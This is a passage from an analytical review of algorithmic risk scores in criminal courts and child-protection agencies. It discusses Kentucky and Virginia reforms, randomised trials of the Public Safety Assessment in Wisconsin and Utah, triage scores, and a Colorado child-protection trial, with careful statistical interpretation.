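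The simulation estimates how much better outcomes could be if judges always followed the algorithm, which means setting *s* to 1 in the formula. If New York's judges had instead switched to the algorithm's recommendation in a random fifth of the cases where they disagreed with it, the reduction would have been about 5 per cent rather than 24.7 per cent. It would have been smaller still if they had kept to their own decisions in the cases that mattered most, for example by continuing to release high-risk people with minor charges.

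Stevenson and Doleac point out that most of the early economic research on these tools assumed, at least implicitly, that judges would follow the recommendations. The reforms in Kentucky and Virginia show what happened when judges were free to disagree.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky's law gave its checklist a good chance of changing outcomes, because the checklist recommended release without money bail far more often than judges had been granting it. The recommendation therefore differed from judges' usual decision in many cases, and Albright found that judges switched to the recommendation in a fair number of them.

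Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) uses records of more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges considerably altered the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants who left jail before trial rose only a little. Both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. With more defendants released, missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

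The small rise in releases is less surprising because some defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway. Releasing them without money bail doesn't change whether they are detained, though it may matter a great deal to their families' finances.

The gap between Black and white defendants widened after the reform. Stevenson and Doleac, summarising the research, attribute this largely to some regions taking up the tool more than others. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different regional trends.

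Kentucky's results also do not isolate the score's effect. The law replaced arrests with citations for many misdemeanours, which probably left the courts with more serious charges on average. That could hold down the release rate whatever judges thought of the score.

### What Virginia's judges did with a low-risk label

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude from case studies of Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them. The Virginia evidence is stronger because some defendants were ineligible for the score and could serve as a comparison group.

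Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and the state's sentencing commission built a risk score to choose them. Courts used it statewide from July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked on the cover sheet, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

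Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tool's recommendation made a difference by comparing people on either side of the cutoff, who differed very little except in the recommendation. Those who just qualified for a recommendation against jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be sent there, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges still imposed jail or prison on more than half of all the people who received that recommendation.

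To estimate the policy's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares eligible and ineligible defendants before and after July 2002, using about 65,000 cases. The chance of incarceration rose by 1.0 percentage point among eligible defendants relative to ineligible ones, with a standard error of 0.8, so there was no clear change. The chance of a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.5. When the three years were counted from release instead, the rise was 1.6 points and statistically significant. The policy was meant to reduce incarceration, and those who expected better targeting also hoped for less crime, but the study found neither reduction.

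Incarceration stayed level because judges became more lenient towards people with low scores but harsher towards people without the recommendation. The legislature had intended the tool only to spare people incarceration. In the earlier version of the study, sentences became about 7 per cent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10 per cent longer for the fifth with the highest.

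A second tool, for sex offenders, could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. People just above the first cutoff received sentences about a third longer than people just below it. But after Virginia introduced the tool, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24 per cent shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac think that judges could use a low score to defend themselves if they were criticised for leniency, and several judges told them so. Albright's proposed explanation for Kentucky also involves protection from blame.

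### Why reoffending did not fall

If judges jailed riskier people and spared safer ones, we would expect less crime with the same number of prison beds. That drop didn't happen, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this was because prison made people more likely to offend afterwards. People just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven.

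I would not rely on the exact figures. An 8-point fall in new charges is large for a 6-point rise in incarceration, even with longer sentences, and the effect was not statistically significant when measured by convictions instead of charges. But the direction suggests that individual switches did affect crime, and that their effects cancelled out because jailing some people prevented offences while sparing others allowed some.

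A swap like that reduces crime only to the extent that the tool can tell which of the two people is more likely to reoffend, and Virginia's tool could not do this well, with an AUC of 0.579. To see whether a better tool was possible, Stevenson and Doleac trained a machine-learning model on much more information, including race, and reached only 0.591. They suggest that tools elsewhere score higher partly because they cover more varied groups, in which many pairs of people are easy to rank. Virginia's tool covered only people convicted of a few types of nonviolent offence.

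We can estimate a rough upper limit on the possible gain. Among people who were not sent to jail or prison, the tenth with the highest scores were about 14 percentage points more likely to reoffend than the tenth with the lowest. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases judges had jailed 50 more people from the top tenth and 50 fewer from the bottom tenth. Even if jail prevented every offence for three years, this would reduce the number of reoffenders by only 7 per 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. The real swap was probably smaller and less well targeted, so a large fall in crime was unlikely.

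Judges' leniency towards young people made the swap even less effective. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the 9 points added by five or more previous spells in jail or prison. Yet among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from incarceration. Judges were therefore most reluctant to lock up some of the people the tool rated most likely to reoffend.

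The tool made sentences harsher for young people, but less than it would have if judges had always followed it. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full adherence under several sets of assumptions. The table gives the range of results, in percentage points, alongside their estimates of what actually happened.

| Change in the chance of incarceration | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
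|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | 0 to +1 | −19 to +5 |
| Under 23, compared with older defendants | +4 to +5 | +8 to +16 |
| Black, compared with white defendants | −3 to 0 | −2 to +3 |

In three of the four simulations, full adherence cut incarceration by 7 to 19 points. In the fourth, incarceration rose by 5 points, apparently because of the method, which gives each high-risk defendant the average sentence of similar people. That average is above zero if any of those people went to prison, so everyone in the high-risk group is counted as going to jail.

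Full adherence would thus have met the legislature's main goal, but it would have put more young people behind bars. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulations also suggested slightly more reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac describe a trade-off between reducing incarceration and avoiding longer sentences for young people. A judge who refused to follow the tool for a 20-year-old may have been making that trade-off deliberately.

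### The courts that used the score most

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentencing statewide, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a relative increase of up to about 12 per cent in Black defendants' sentences. They also examined the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff, and who therefore seemed to respond most to the tool. In those judges' courts, Black defendants' sentences grew about 17 per cent longer relative to white defendants' after 2002. Their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, though this result is only marginally significant.

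Black defendants in Virginia had higher scores, so a judge who followed the tool closely would treat them more harshly on average. Judges were also lenient more often with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) attribute the tool's disappointing results to this kind of selective adherence, which they trace at least partly to judges having goals that were not built into the algorithm.

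The racial result points to a possible problem but is not a settled finding. The most responsive judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and Stevenson and Doleac hesitate to generalise from it. The result comes from the 2019 version of their study, and they left it out of the abstract of the version published in 2024.

Courts that used the tool more heavily had no detectable fall in reoffending either, and their judges protected young defendants about as much as judges elsewhere did.

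The tool's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Judges spared 45 to 50 per cent of people with a low-risk label in the early years, but only 35 to 40 per cent by 2017. Training and novelty may have drawn attention to the tool at first, or judges may have tried it and decided that they learned little from it. In a statewide survey, one judge compared using it to consulting a psychic, and only half of the judges said that they always or almost always considered it.

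### Reforms followed by less detention

Results have been better elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of what happened when courts and other agencies adopted risk assessment tools. The odds of incarceration were lower with the tools (odds ratio 0.63), as were the odds of reoffending (0.85).

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but the reduction in jailing would be substantial if it were real. An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower a jailing rate of 50 per cent to 39 per cent. A reoffending rate of 30 per cent would fall to about 27 per cent. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

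Much of this research compares a place before and after it adopted a tool, a design whose weaknesses are easy to see in Kentucky. When the state replaced its old checklist with the PSA in July 2013, the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that courts had cut crime among released defendants by close to 15 per cent while releasing more people. The foundation had funded the tool. In the underlying figures, as given in the ABA Journal, the arrest rate among released defendants fell from 10 per cent over the previous four years to 8.5 per cent, and the share released rose from 68 to 70 per cent.

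But many of the new cases were still open when the foundation counted the arrests, so people who had been released could still be arrested before their cases closed. Stevenson found that once those cases had closed, the arrest rate was about 11 per cent, slightly higher than before the PSA.

Waiting for cases to close fixes that problem, but others remain. Crime rates, policing and the mix of people who come to court change from year to year. Places also rarely adopt a tool by itself. They may rewrite their bail rules, train judges or expand supervision at the same time, and any of these could reduce detention without the score. A comparison group unaffected by the reform, such as Virginia's ineligible defendants, can remove the general trends, but it can't separate the effect of the score from that of other changes that reach the same people at the same time.

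Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, is an unusually clear example because researchers could see at what point in each case the change occurred. In 2014, the county switched to the PSA from another risk assessment and changed related policies. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county then used less money bail and released more people on a written promise or unsecured bond. A smaller share of defendants stayed in jail than MDRC estimates would have without the reforms. The evaluation found no evidence of a change in the share who made all their court appearances or the share charged with new crimes.

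However, most of the changes in release conditions came before staff had completed the PSA report, so the score could not have caused them. MDRC concludes that the information in the PSA had at most a small effect on the conditions judges set. The county detained fewer people without measurable harm to public safety, but this was mostly due to other parts of the reform.

The reforms also led to fewer guilty pleas and convictions, an effect that no validation study would have predicted. This may be because people who were already at home had less reason to plead guilty to get out of jail. The effect of a changed decision, *e*, therefore depends on which outcome we count. Releasing more people in Mecklenburg barely changed court attendance but may have kept some of them from being convicted.

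## Randomised trials of a pretrial score in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers can separate the effect of a score from that of other reforms by showing it to judges in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. A team led by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran such trials of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four counties in Utah.

### Even and odd case numbers

In Dane County, a clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and nobody else knew the upcoming numbers. Court staff computed the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years.

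The last digit of a case number has nothing to do with the defendant, so apart from chance the two groups should differ only in the printout. Greiner and colleagues report that the county also shortened the wait for a first hearing, used more text reminders and issued more citations in place of arrests. Some of these changes came before the trial and some during it. They do not invalidate the trial, because they applied to even-numbered and odd-numbered cases alike.

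Defendants were not supposed to know whether the commissioner had a printout. Someone who learns that a tool has rated them likely to miss court might behave differently for that reason alone. If defendants don't know, the printout can affect their behaviour only by changing the commissioner's order. Some defendants in Dane County may have known, because the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the printout and could have mentioned it. This is much less likely in Utah, where judges decided from files without a hearing.

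### Modest changes in bail, none in outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, they ordered signature bonds in 45 per cent of cases with the printout and 58 per cent without it. Low cash bail mostly replaced those bonds. With the printout, bail of up to $500 rose from 19 to 30 per cent of cases, while higher bail barely changed. In the trial's first year, Greiner and colleagues had also found that the types and amounts of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout.

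The printout had no detectable effect on defendants' behaviour. Police made a new arrest before the case ended in 28 per cent of cases with the printout and 27 per cent without it. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial disparity.

The result for days in jail may help explain the others. If many defendants could pay $500 or less, the printout often raised the price of release without changing who was released. People with high scores may instead have stayed longer while people with low scores left sooner, by roughly equal amounts.

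### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, so the table gives ranges that show how large an effect could have been missed. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of people with each outcome among 4,445 first arrests. The ranges are calculated from those counts and are not adjusted for differences between defendants.

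| Outcome | Printout shown (2,210 people) | Printout withheld (2,235 people) | Difference | 95% range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 31.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 | −0.2 to +5.2 |
| Missed hearing | 20.9% | 21.1% | −0.2 | −2.6 to +2.2 |
| New violent arrest | 8.5% | 8.2% | +0.3 | −1.4 to +1.9 |

(Differences are in percentage points. The rates of new arrest are higher than in the final report, presumably because the two analyses use different cases or follow-up periods.)

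Large benefits are very unlikely. The PSA's funder announced a fall of close to 15 per cent in Kentucky. A fall of that size would have taken Dane County's rate of new arrests from 29 to about 25 per cent, which is well outside the range. We can also rule out that missed hearings fell by more than about an eighth.

The table gives only weak evidence of harm. New arrests were 2.5 percentage points more common with the printout, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 13 trials, and one such gap among three outcomes is not surprising.

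The printout could still have small effects in either direction. If it prevented one missed hearing in every 100 cases, a county might well think it worth having, but this trial would probably not have detected an effect that small. The averages could also hide benefits for some defendants and harm to others.

The same commissioners handled cases with and without the printout, so anything they learned from the printouts could have affected their decisions in the odd-numbered cases, which had none. The trial would then understate the difference between a court that has the PSA and a court that has never used it. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen, and cite evidence from the trial that is consistent with their assumption. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns the Dane County cases to simulated judges to examine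 how judges' biases could shift a trial's estimate of the effect on decisions.

### Early data and final data

Much of the statistical work on the Dane County trial uses only part of its data. The interim report by Greiner and colleagues covered 2,262 arrests from the first 12 of the 30 months, with one year of follow-up instead of two. They estimated that this was about 20 per cent of the information the trial would eventually produce, and warned that it was too early for firm conclusions.

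Ben-Michael and colleagues used 1,891 first arrests from this early period, as did Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Both teams left out later arrests because the commissioner's order at a person's first hearing may affect whether that person is arrested again and so has a second hearing.

In a 2020 paper, Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on decisions or behaviour, but they saw some signs that it made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. Women received signature bonds in 84 per cent of cases with the printout and 79 per cent without it. The data included only 400 women, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

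### Measuring a change in errors without counting the errors

The trial can also show whether the printout helped commissioners make fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues define two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can count the false positives, but the trial still shows how much the printout changed their number.

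The argument needs some notation, with new arrests as the outcome.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Z* | 1 if the commissioner has the printout, 0 if not |
| *A* | The recommendation: 1 for cash bail, 0 for a signature bond |
| *D*(1), *D*(0) | What the commissioner would order with the printout and without it, coded like *A* |
| *Y*(1), *Y*(0) | Whether a new arrest would follow cash bail and a signature bond: 1 for yes, 0 for no |

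(The number in brackets refers to the printout after *D* and to the bail order after *Y*.)

For each defendant we see only one of the two decisions and one of the two outcomes. The counts in the 2020 paper by Imai and colleagues give these figures for every 1,000 cases:

| Result | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (correct) | 524 | 531 |
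| Cash bail (behaviour on a signature bond unknown) | 252 | 256 |

There were 11 fewer observed false negatives with the printout. The false positives are among the people who received cash bail, but we can't identify which people they are.

Let *N* be the number of people in every 1,000 who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. We don't know *N*, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the printout, 524 of these people received signature bonds, so *N* − 524 received cash bail needlessly. With the printout, 531 received signature bonds, so *N* − 531 received cash bail needlessly. The printout therefore reduced false positives by 7 per 1,000, whatever *N* is.

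In symbols, each group's false positives and correct signature bonds add up to the same total:

Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(1) = 1) + Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(1) = 0) = Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(0) = 1) + Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(0) = 0).

The second term on each side is observable, so rearranging gives the difference between the first terms. The argument would fail if defendants knew about the printout and behaved differently because of it, since *N* would then differ between the groups.

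Before rounding, the two changes add up to about 17 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, or 1.7 percentage points. The margin of error on this simple comparison is about 7 points either way, so the printout could have noticeably reduced or increased the commissioners' errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for recorded facts about each case. They found no significant change in errors for new arrests, violent arrests or missed hearings.

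### What if the recommendation had been the decision?

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the accuracy of the PSA's recommendations with that of the commissioners' decisions, because when the two agree they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they differ affect the comparison.

When commissioners did not have the PSA printout, their decisions differed from its recommendation in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner ordered a signature bond, so we know how the person behaved on a signature bond. Everyone in this group who had no new arrest would have been a false positive for the PSA. In the other 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail, so we don't know how the person would have behaved on a signature bond.

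In the worst case for the commissioners, none of those 89 people would have had a new arrest, and the commissioners would have 89 false positives that the PSA avoided. The PSA would still have more false positives overall if more than 89 of the 195 had no new arrest. The number is probably well above 89, because 70 per cent of everyone who received a signature bond without the printout had no new arrest.

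Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the difference by making the most and least favourable assumptions about the hidden cases. Data from the group with the printout help to narrow these bounds. When commissioners had the printout, they ordered signature bonds for more of the people whom the PSA recommended releasing, so the researchers could observe how more of those people behaved.

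Following the PSA alone would have produced more false positives (needless cash bail) than the commissioners' decisions did for all three outcomes, even at the lower bound. This increase was especially large for non-white defendants. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For violent arrests, the PSA's total error rate was also clearly higher.

Whether the commissioners' unaided decisions are better than the PSA alone depends on how bad each kind of error is. The unaided decisions are better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing after a signature bond. When the outcome is a violent arrest instead of a missed hearing, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data are inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

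This is partly a verdict on the county's framework, which called for cash bail more often than the commissioners set it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the commissioners and produced more false positives. The prompt said to set bail if the risks were "too high" without defining a threshold, so the result may reflect the threshold the model used more than how well it judged risk.

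### Did the score predict too weakly?

One of Danser and colleagues' two best guesses about why there was no effect on outcomes is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

Commissioners' decisions could partly explain that pattern. If they gave people with high scores closer supervision, or kept the most unreliable of them in jail, those released would look safer than their scores suggest. But commissioners ordered signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases, which limits how much these decisions could have distorted the results.

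The PSA has predicted somewhat better outside Dane County. *PSA Research*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, summarises validation studies from other places. The AUC for new arrests was 0.61 in Pierce County, Washington, 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia, and 0.68 in Thurston County, Washington. In New Jersey, 9 per cent of people with the lowest new-arrest score faced a new charge while on release, and 53 per cent of those with the highest score did. Weak prediction in Dane County may therefore be a local problem, and a trial in another county could turn out differently.

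The other explanation would apply to any tool, however accurate. Danser and colleagues estimate that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. The rest would get into trouble or stay out of it whatever the commissioner ordered.

If that is right, the trial had little chance of finding an effect. In the early data, the printout raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. If 5 per cent of the defendants in those cases respond to bail, the printout altered the behaviour of about 3 people in every 1,000. Some of those changes would be for the worse, because the printout also led commissioners to replace cash bail with signature bonds. An effect that small is well within the ranges in the table of outcomes, so the trial could have produced a null result even if the score predicted well.

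### Four ways to respond to bail

Imai and colleagues sort people into four groups by what they would do under each order, which helps to interpret the 5 per cent.

| Group | If released without cash bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Arrested either way (the researchers' term is "hopeless") | New arrest | New arrest |

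Cash bail does some good only in the preventable group. It does harm in the backlash group, which might include someone who loses a job while in jail and then steals. In the other two groups, it costs defendants money and may keep them in jail without preventing anything.

A risk score estimates the chance of a new arrest after release, so it gives the same rating to someone whose new arrest cash bail would prevent and to someone who would be arrested with or without it. The error rates above also treat these two people alike. They count cash bail as correct for both, although it prevents an arrest only for the first.

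The 5 per cent in Dane County is an estimate of the preventable group. Danser and colleagues describe the other 95 per cent as people who would behave the same way under either order, which assumes that there is no backlash group. Nobody can check this directly. Suppose that 30 per cent of people have a new arrest after release and 25 per cent of similar people have one after cash bail. These rates would occur if 5 per cent of people would be arrested only if released (the preventable group) and nobody would be arrested only if given cash bail (the backlash group). They would also occur if the preventable group were 15 per cent and the backlash group 10 per cent.

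Those two rates are also hard to estimate, because the trial randomised the printout but left the bail order to the commissioner. People who received cash bail may have been riskier in ways the data omit, since the researchers had no record of everything the lawyers said in the hearings. If so, bail will look less effective than it is, and the true share could be above 5 per cent.

The 5 per cent estimate, if right, is not negligible. About 30 in every 100 people on signature bonds in the early data had a new arrest. If cash bail could have prevented 5 of those 30, imposing it on everyone would prevent one new arrest in six, but 95 in every 100 people would face cash bail for no benefit.

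### The Utah trial

The Utah trial covered Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties, and Imai and colleagues analyse 9,855 first arrests from it. The researchers randomised by defendant, so a person arrested several times stayed in the same group. Judges logged in to an online system and read the charges, the arresting officer's one- or two-paragraph description of the incident, and the results of any criminal history search they chose to run. About half of the defendants' files also contained the PSA. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

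Because there was no hearing, the researchers could obtain the documents that the judges had seen. They used a language model to condense each officer's account into a short set of numbers, and compared people whose files looked alike but who received different orders. This comparison also assumes that, among people with similar files, the judge's choice is unrelated to how those people would behave, which the trial's randomisation does not guarantee. The assumption is more believable here than in Dane County, though the condensed account could lose the detail that swayed the judge. If the assumption holds, researchers can estimate the results of following the PSA alone, whereas in Dane County they could only set bounds.

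The PSA separated people by risk in Utah. Among people whom judges released on recognisance without seeing the PSA, 9.8 per cent of those it would have recommended for release had a new arrest within two years, compared with 17.4 per cent of the others.

Showing judges the PSA raised the share of people they released on recognisance by 5.3 percentage points. Combining the published figures for each type of case gives overall new-arrest rates of about 17.1 per cent with the PSA and 16.3 per cent without it. This difference of 0.8 points could be due to chance, and the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.6 points and a rise of 2.3.

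Decisions based on the PSA alone would have been far more lenient than those of Utah's judges, but harsher than those of Dane County's commissioners. The difference comes from each place's framework, its officials and the people its police arrest, so the PSA alone would not necessarily produce too many false positives in other courts.

### From risk scores to triage scores

Imai and colleagues propose replacing the risk score with a "triage score", which estimates a person's chance of belonging to each of the four groups. Suppose two people each have a 40 per cent chance of a new arrest if released, and cash bail would cut the first person's chance to 10 per cent but leave the second person's at 40. If a cash bail order does a fifth as much harm as a new arrest, ordering bail would reduce the total expected harm in the first case and increase it in the second.

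| | Harm from release | Harm from cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Person who responds to bail | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Person who does not respond | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 |

Cash bail is the better choice for the first person and release for the second, but a risk score would treat them identically.

The framework can also include regret, an added loss that depends on what would have happened under the other order. A judge who sets cash bail for a safe person has imposed it for nothing, and a court may want to count that as worse than bail that prevented a crime. Because nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, Imai and colleagues add one loss for the outcome that occurs to another for the outcome under the other order, with no extra term for particular pairs of outcomes. The average loss then depends only on the rate of new arrests under each order, and researchers can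 estimate it without knowing the size of the four groups.

Whether Utah's judges decided better with the PSA depends on how restrictive orders are weighed against new arrests. The PSA reduced cash bail and other restrictive orders by 5.3 percentage points and may have raised new arrests by 0.8 points. In the simplest case, a new arrest is equally bad after either order and there is no regret. On these raw figures, judges then did better with the PSA if a restrictive order is at least about a sixth as bad as a new arrest. Allowing for chance in the arrest figures, that threshold could be as high as two-fifths, or there might be no trade-off because the PSA did not raise arrests.

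Imai and colleagues tested many combinations of penalties and again found that the result depended on the values chosen. As the penalty for cash bail rose, judges with the PSA clearly did better across a wider range of the other values. Adding a little regret also tended to widen that range, but the effect faded at higher levels of regret because the formula then also penalises release more. For some combinations, neither judges with the PSA nor those without it clearly did better.

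The researchers also searched for simple rules that would have done the least harm. When missed hearings were the outcome and regret was low, the best rule used much less cash bail once they counted a missed hearing after cash bail as a harm. A risk score leaves out that harm because it is based only on what happens after release.

Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for courts to use. A court that wanted one would have to decide how bad a needless bail order is compared with a new arrest. It would also need good evidence on how different people respond to bail, which is much harder to get than the arrest records researchers use to build risk scores.

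## Trials and natural experiments in child protection

Judges in Dane County and Utah changed some of their bail orders when they could see the PSA, but this had no detectable effect on arrests. In a randomised trial of a child-protection score in Colorado, by contrast, children made fewer hospital visits for injuries and other signs of harm when staff had seen the score. This happened even though staff were no more likely to investigate children with high scores.

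### Deciding which families to visit

US child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, many from teachers, doctors, police officers and others whom the law requires to report it. Agencies cannot visit every family, so staff read each report, look up the family's records and decide within minutes whether to send an investigator. Nationally, they investigate about half of reports. If they decide against a visit, the family often never learns about the report.

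If staff wrongly decide not to investigate a report, a child may remain in danger, but a needless investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family. The law also limits what staff can decide. In the Colorado county, they must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. They cannot investigate an allegation that falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect, however long the family's record is.

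### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool much like Allegheny County's AFST. A score of 1 meant less than a 0.5 per cent chance of removal from home within two years, a score of 15 meant 14 per cent, and the top score of 20 meant 48 per cent. The tool draws mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation. Its AUC was 0.76.

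Three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning to review new reports and investigated about 30 per cent of them. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams looked up the score after hearing the allegation and before deciding. They did not have to use it, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

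The researchers then counted the children's hospital visits anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the report. The table shows the six kinds of visit they chose in advance as possible signs of maltreatment.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, score hidden | Change with score shown | Probability of so large a change by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 11% |
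| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 7% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 34% |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 6% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 14% |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 59% |

(One visit can count in several rows.)

All six measures fell, but no single fall is conclusive. The true effect on injury visits probably lies between a fall of 43 per cent and a rise of 2 per cent. Grimon and Mills combined the six measures into a single index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a change this large a little less than 5 per cent of the time. For comparison, children the agency took into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children.

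The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index fell by 60 per cent, but the researchers had not specified this comparison or the combined index in advance. Other ways of combining the index's six components gave similar results.

Some results have changed between versions of the study, the latest dated February 2026. An earlier draft reported that staff with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate children with high scores. Grimon and Mills traced that result to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that never consulted the tool, and have since excluded those children.

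### Better choices without following the score

The tool gave a score but did not recommend a decision. If we treat a high score as advice to investigate, showing teams the score did not make them more likely to follow that advice. Teams investigated the same share of reports with and without the score. Without it, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and seeing the score hardly changed this. A researcher who looked only at scores and decisions would conclude that the tool had no influence.

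The hospital records suggest that the score helped the teams decide which children to investigate. Randomisation made the two groups of children equally likely to come to harm before the teams made any decisions. Among children whom the teams chose not to investigate, the index of harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score. Investigations could not have caused this difference, so the score probably helped the teams identify children who would be safe without a visit.

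We can use this to work out what must have happened to the children who did receive a visit.

| Children | Share of all children | Change in harm expected without a visit | Change in recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 70% | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Investigated | 30% | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| All | 100% | 0 | −0.05 |

(Changes compare teams that had the score with teams that did not, in standard deviations. The figures for investigated children follow from the other two rows.)

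If the children who were not investigated were safer than before, those who were investigated must have been in more danger than before, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Their recorded harm was no higher, so investigations must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child than they did without the score. That is a large gain from choosing different families to investigate, equal to more than a third of the gap between foster children and the rest. The figures behind this calculation are imprecise, so the real gain could be much smaller.

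Other evidence also suggests that teams with the tool made better choices about which children to investigate. Investigators, who did not normally know the score, found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had the score and 6 per cent when the team did not. Among the quarter of children with the highest scores, teams without the tool had tended to investigate those with fewer recent signs of harm in their hospital records. This tendency disappeared with the tool, although the teams could not see medical records.

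### What the teams talked about

Grimon and Mills think that because the score summarized the family's history in a single number, the team could spend its time on facts the score did not contain, such as the new allegation and whether something had changed at home.

They tested this using notes that teams typed during discussions. When the score was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The fall in harm also came almost entirely from complicated cases: those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, those that took at least 15 minutes, and those of children who had recently been in hospital.

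This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers chose the word lists themselves, and a team that has just looked at a score based on family history may type "prior" without thinking any harder about the family. Discussions also took about as long as before, so if the score saved time looking up records, the teams used that time for something else. Grimon and Mills accept that a general reminder to think about family history might have worked as well as the score.

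Teams may also have considered how much a visit would help. About 30 per cent of the children with the top score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another visit so soon might add little. Imai and colleagues' triage score likewise separates a person's risk from how much a decision would change that risk.

### Would the score alone have done better?

State law did not allow the score alone to determine which children were investigated, so the trial had no group that worked this way. Grimon and Mills instead applied a hypothetical rule to the group whose teams had no tool. Under this rule, the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores would be investigated.

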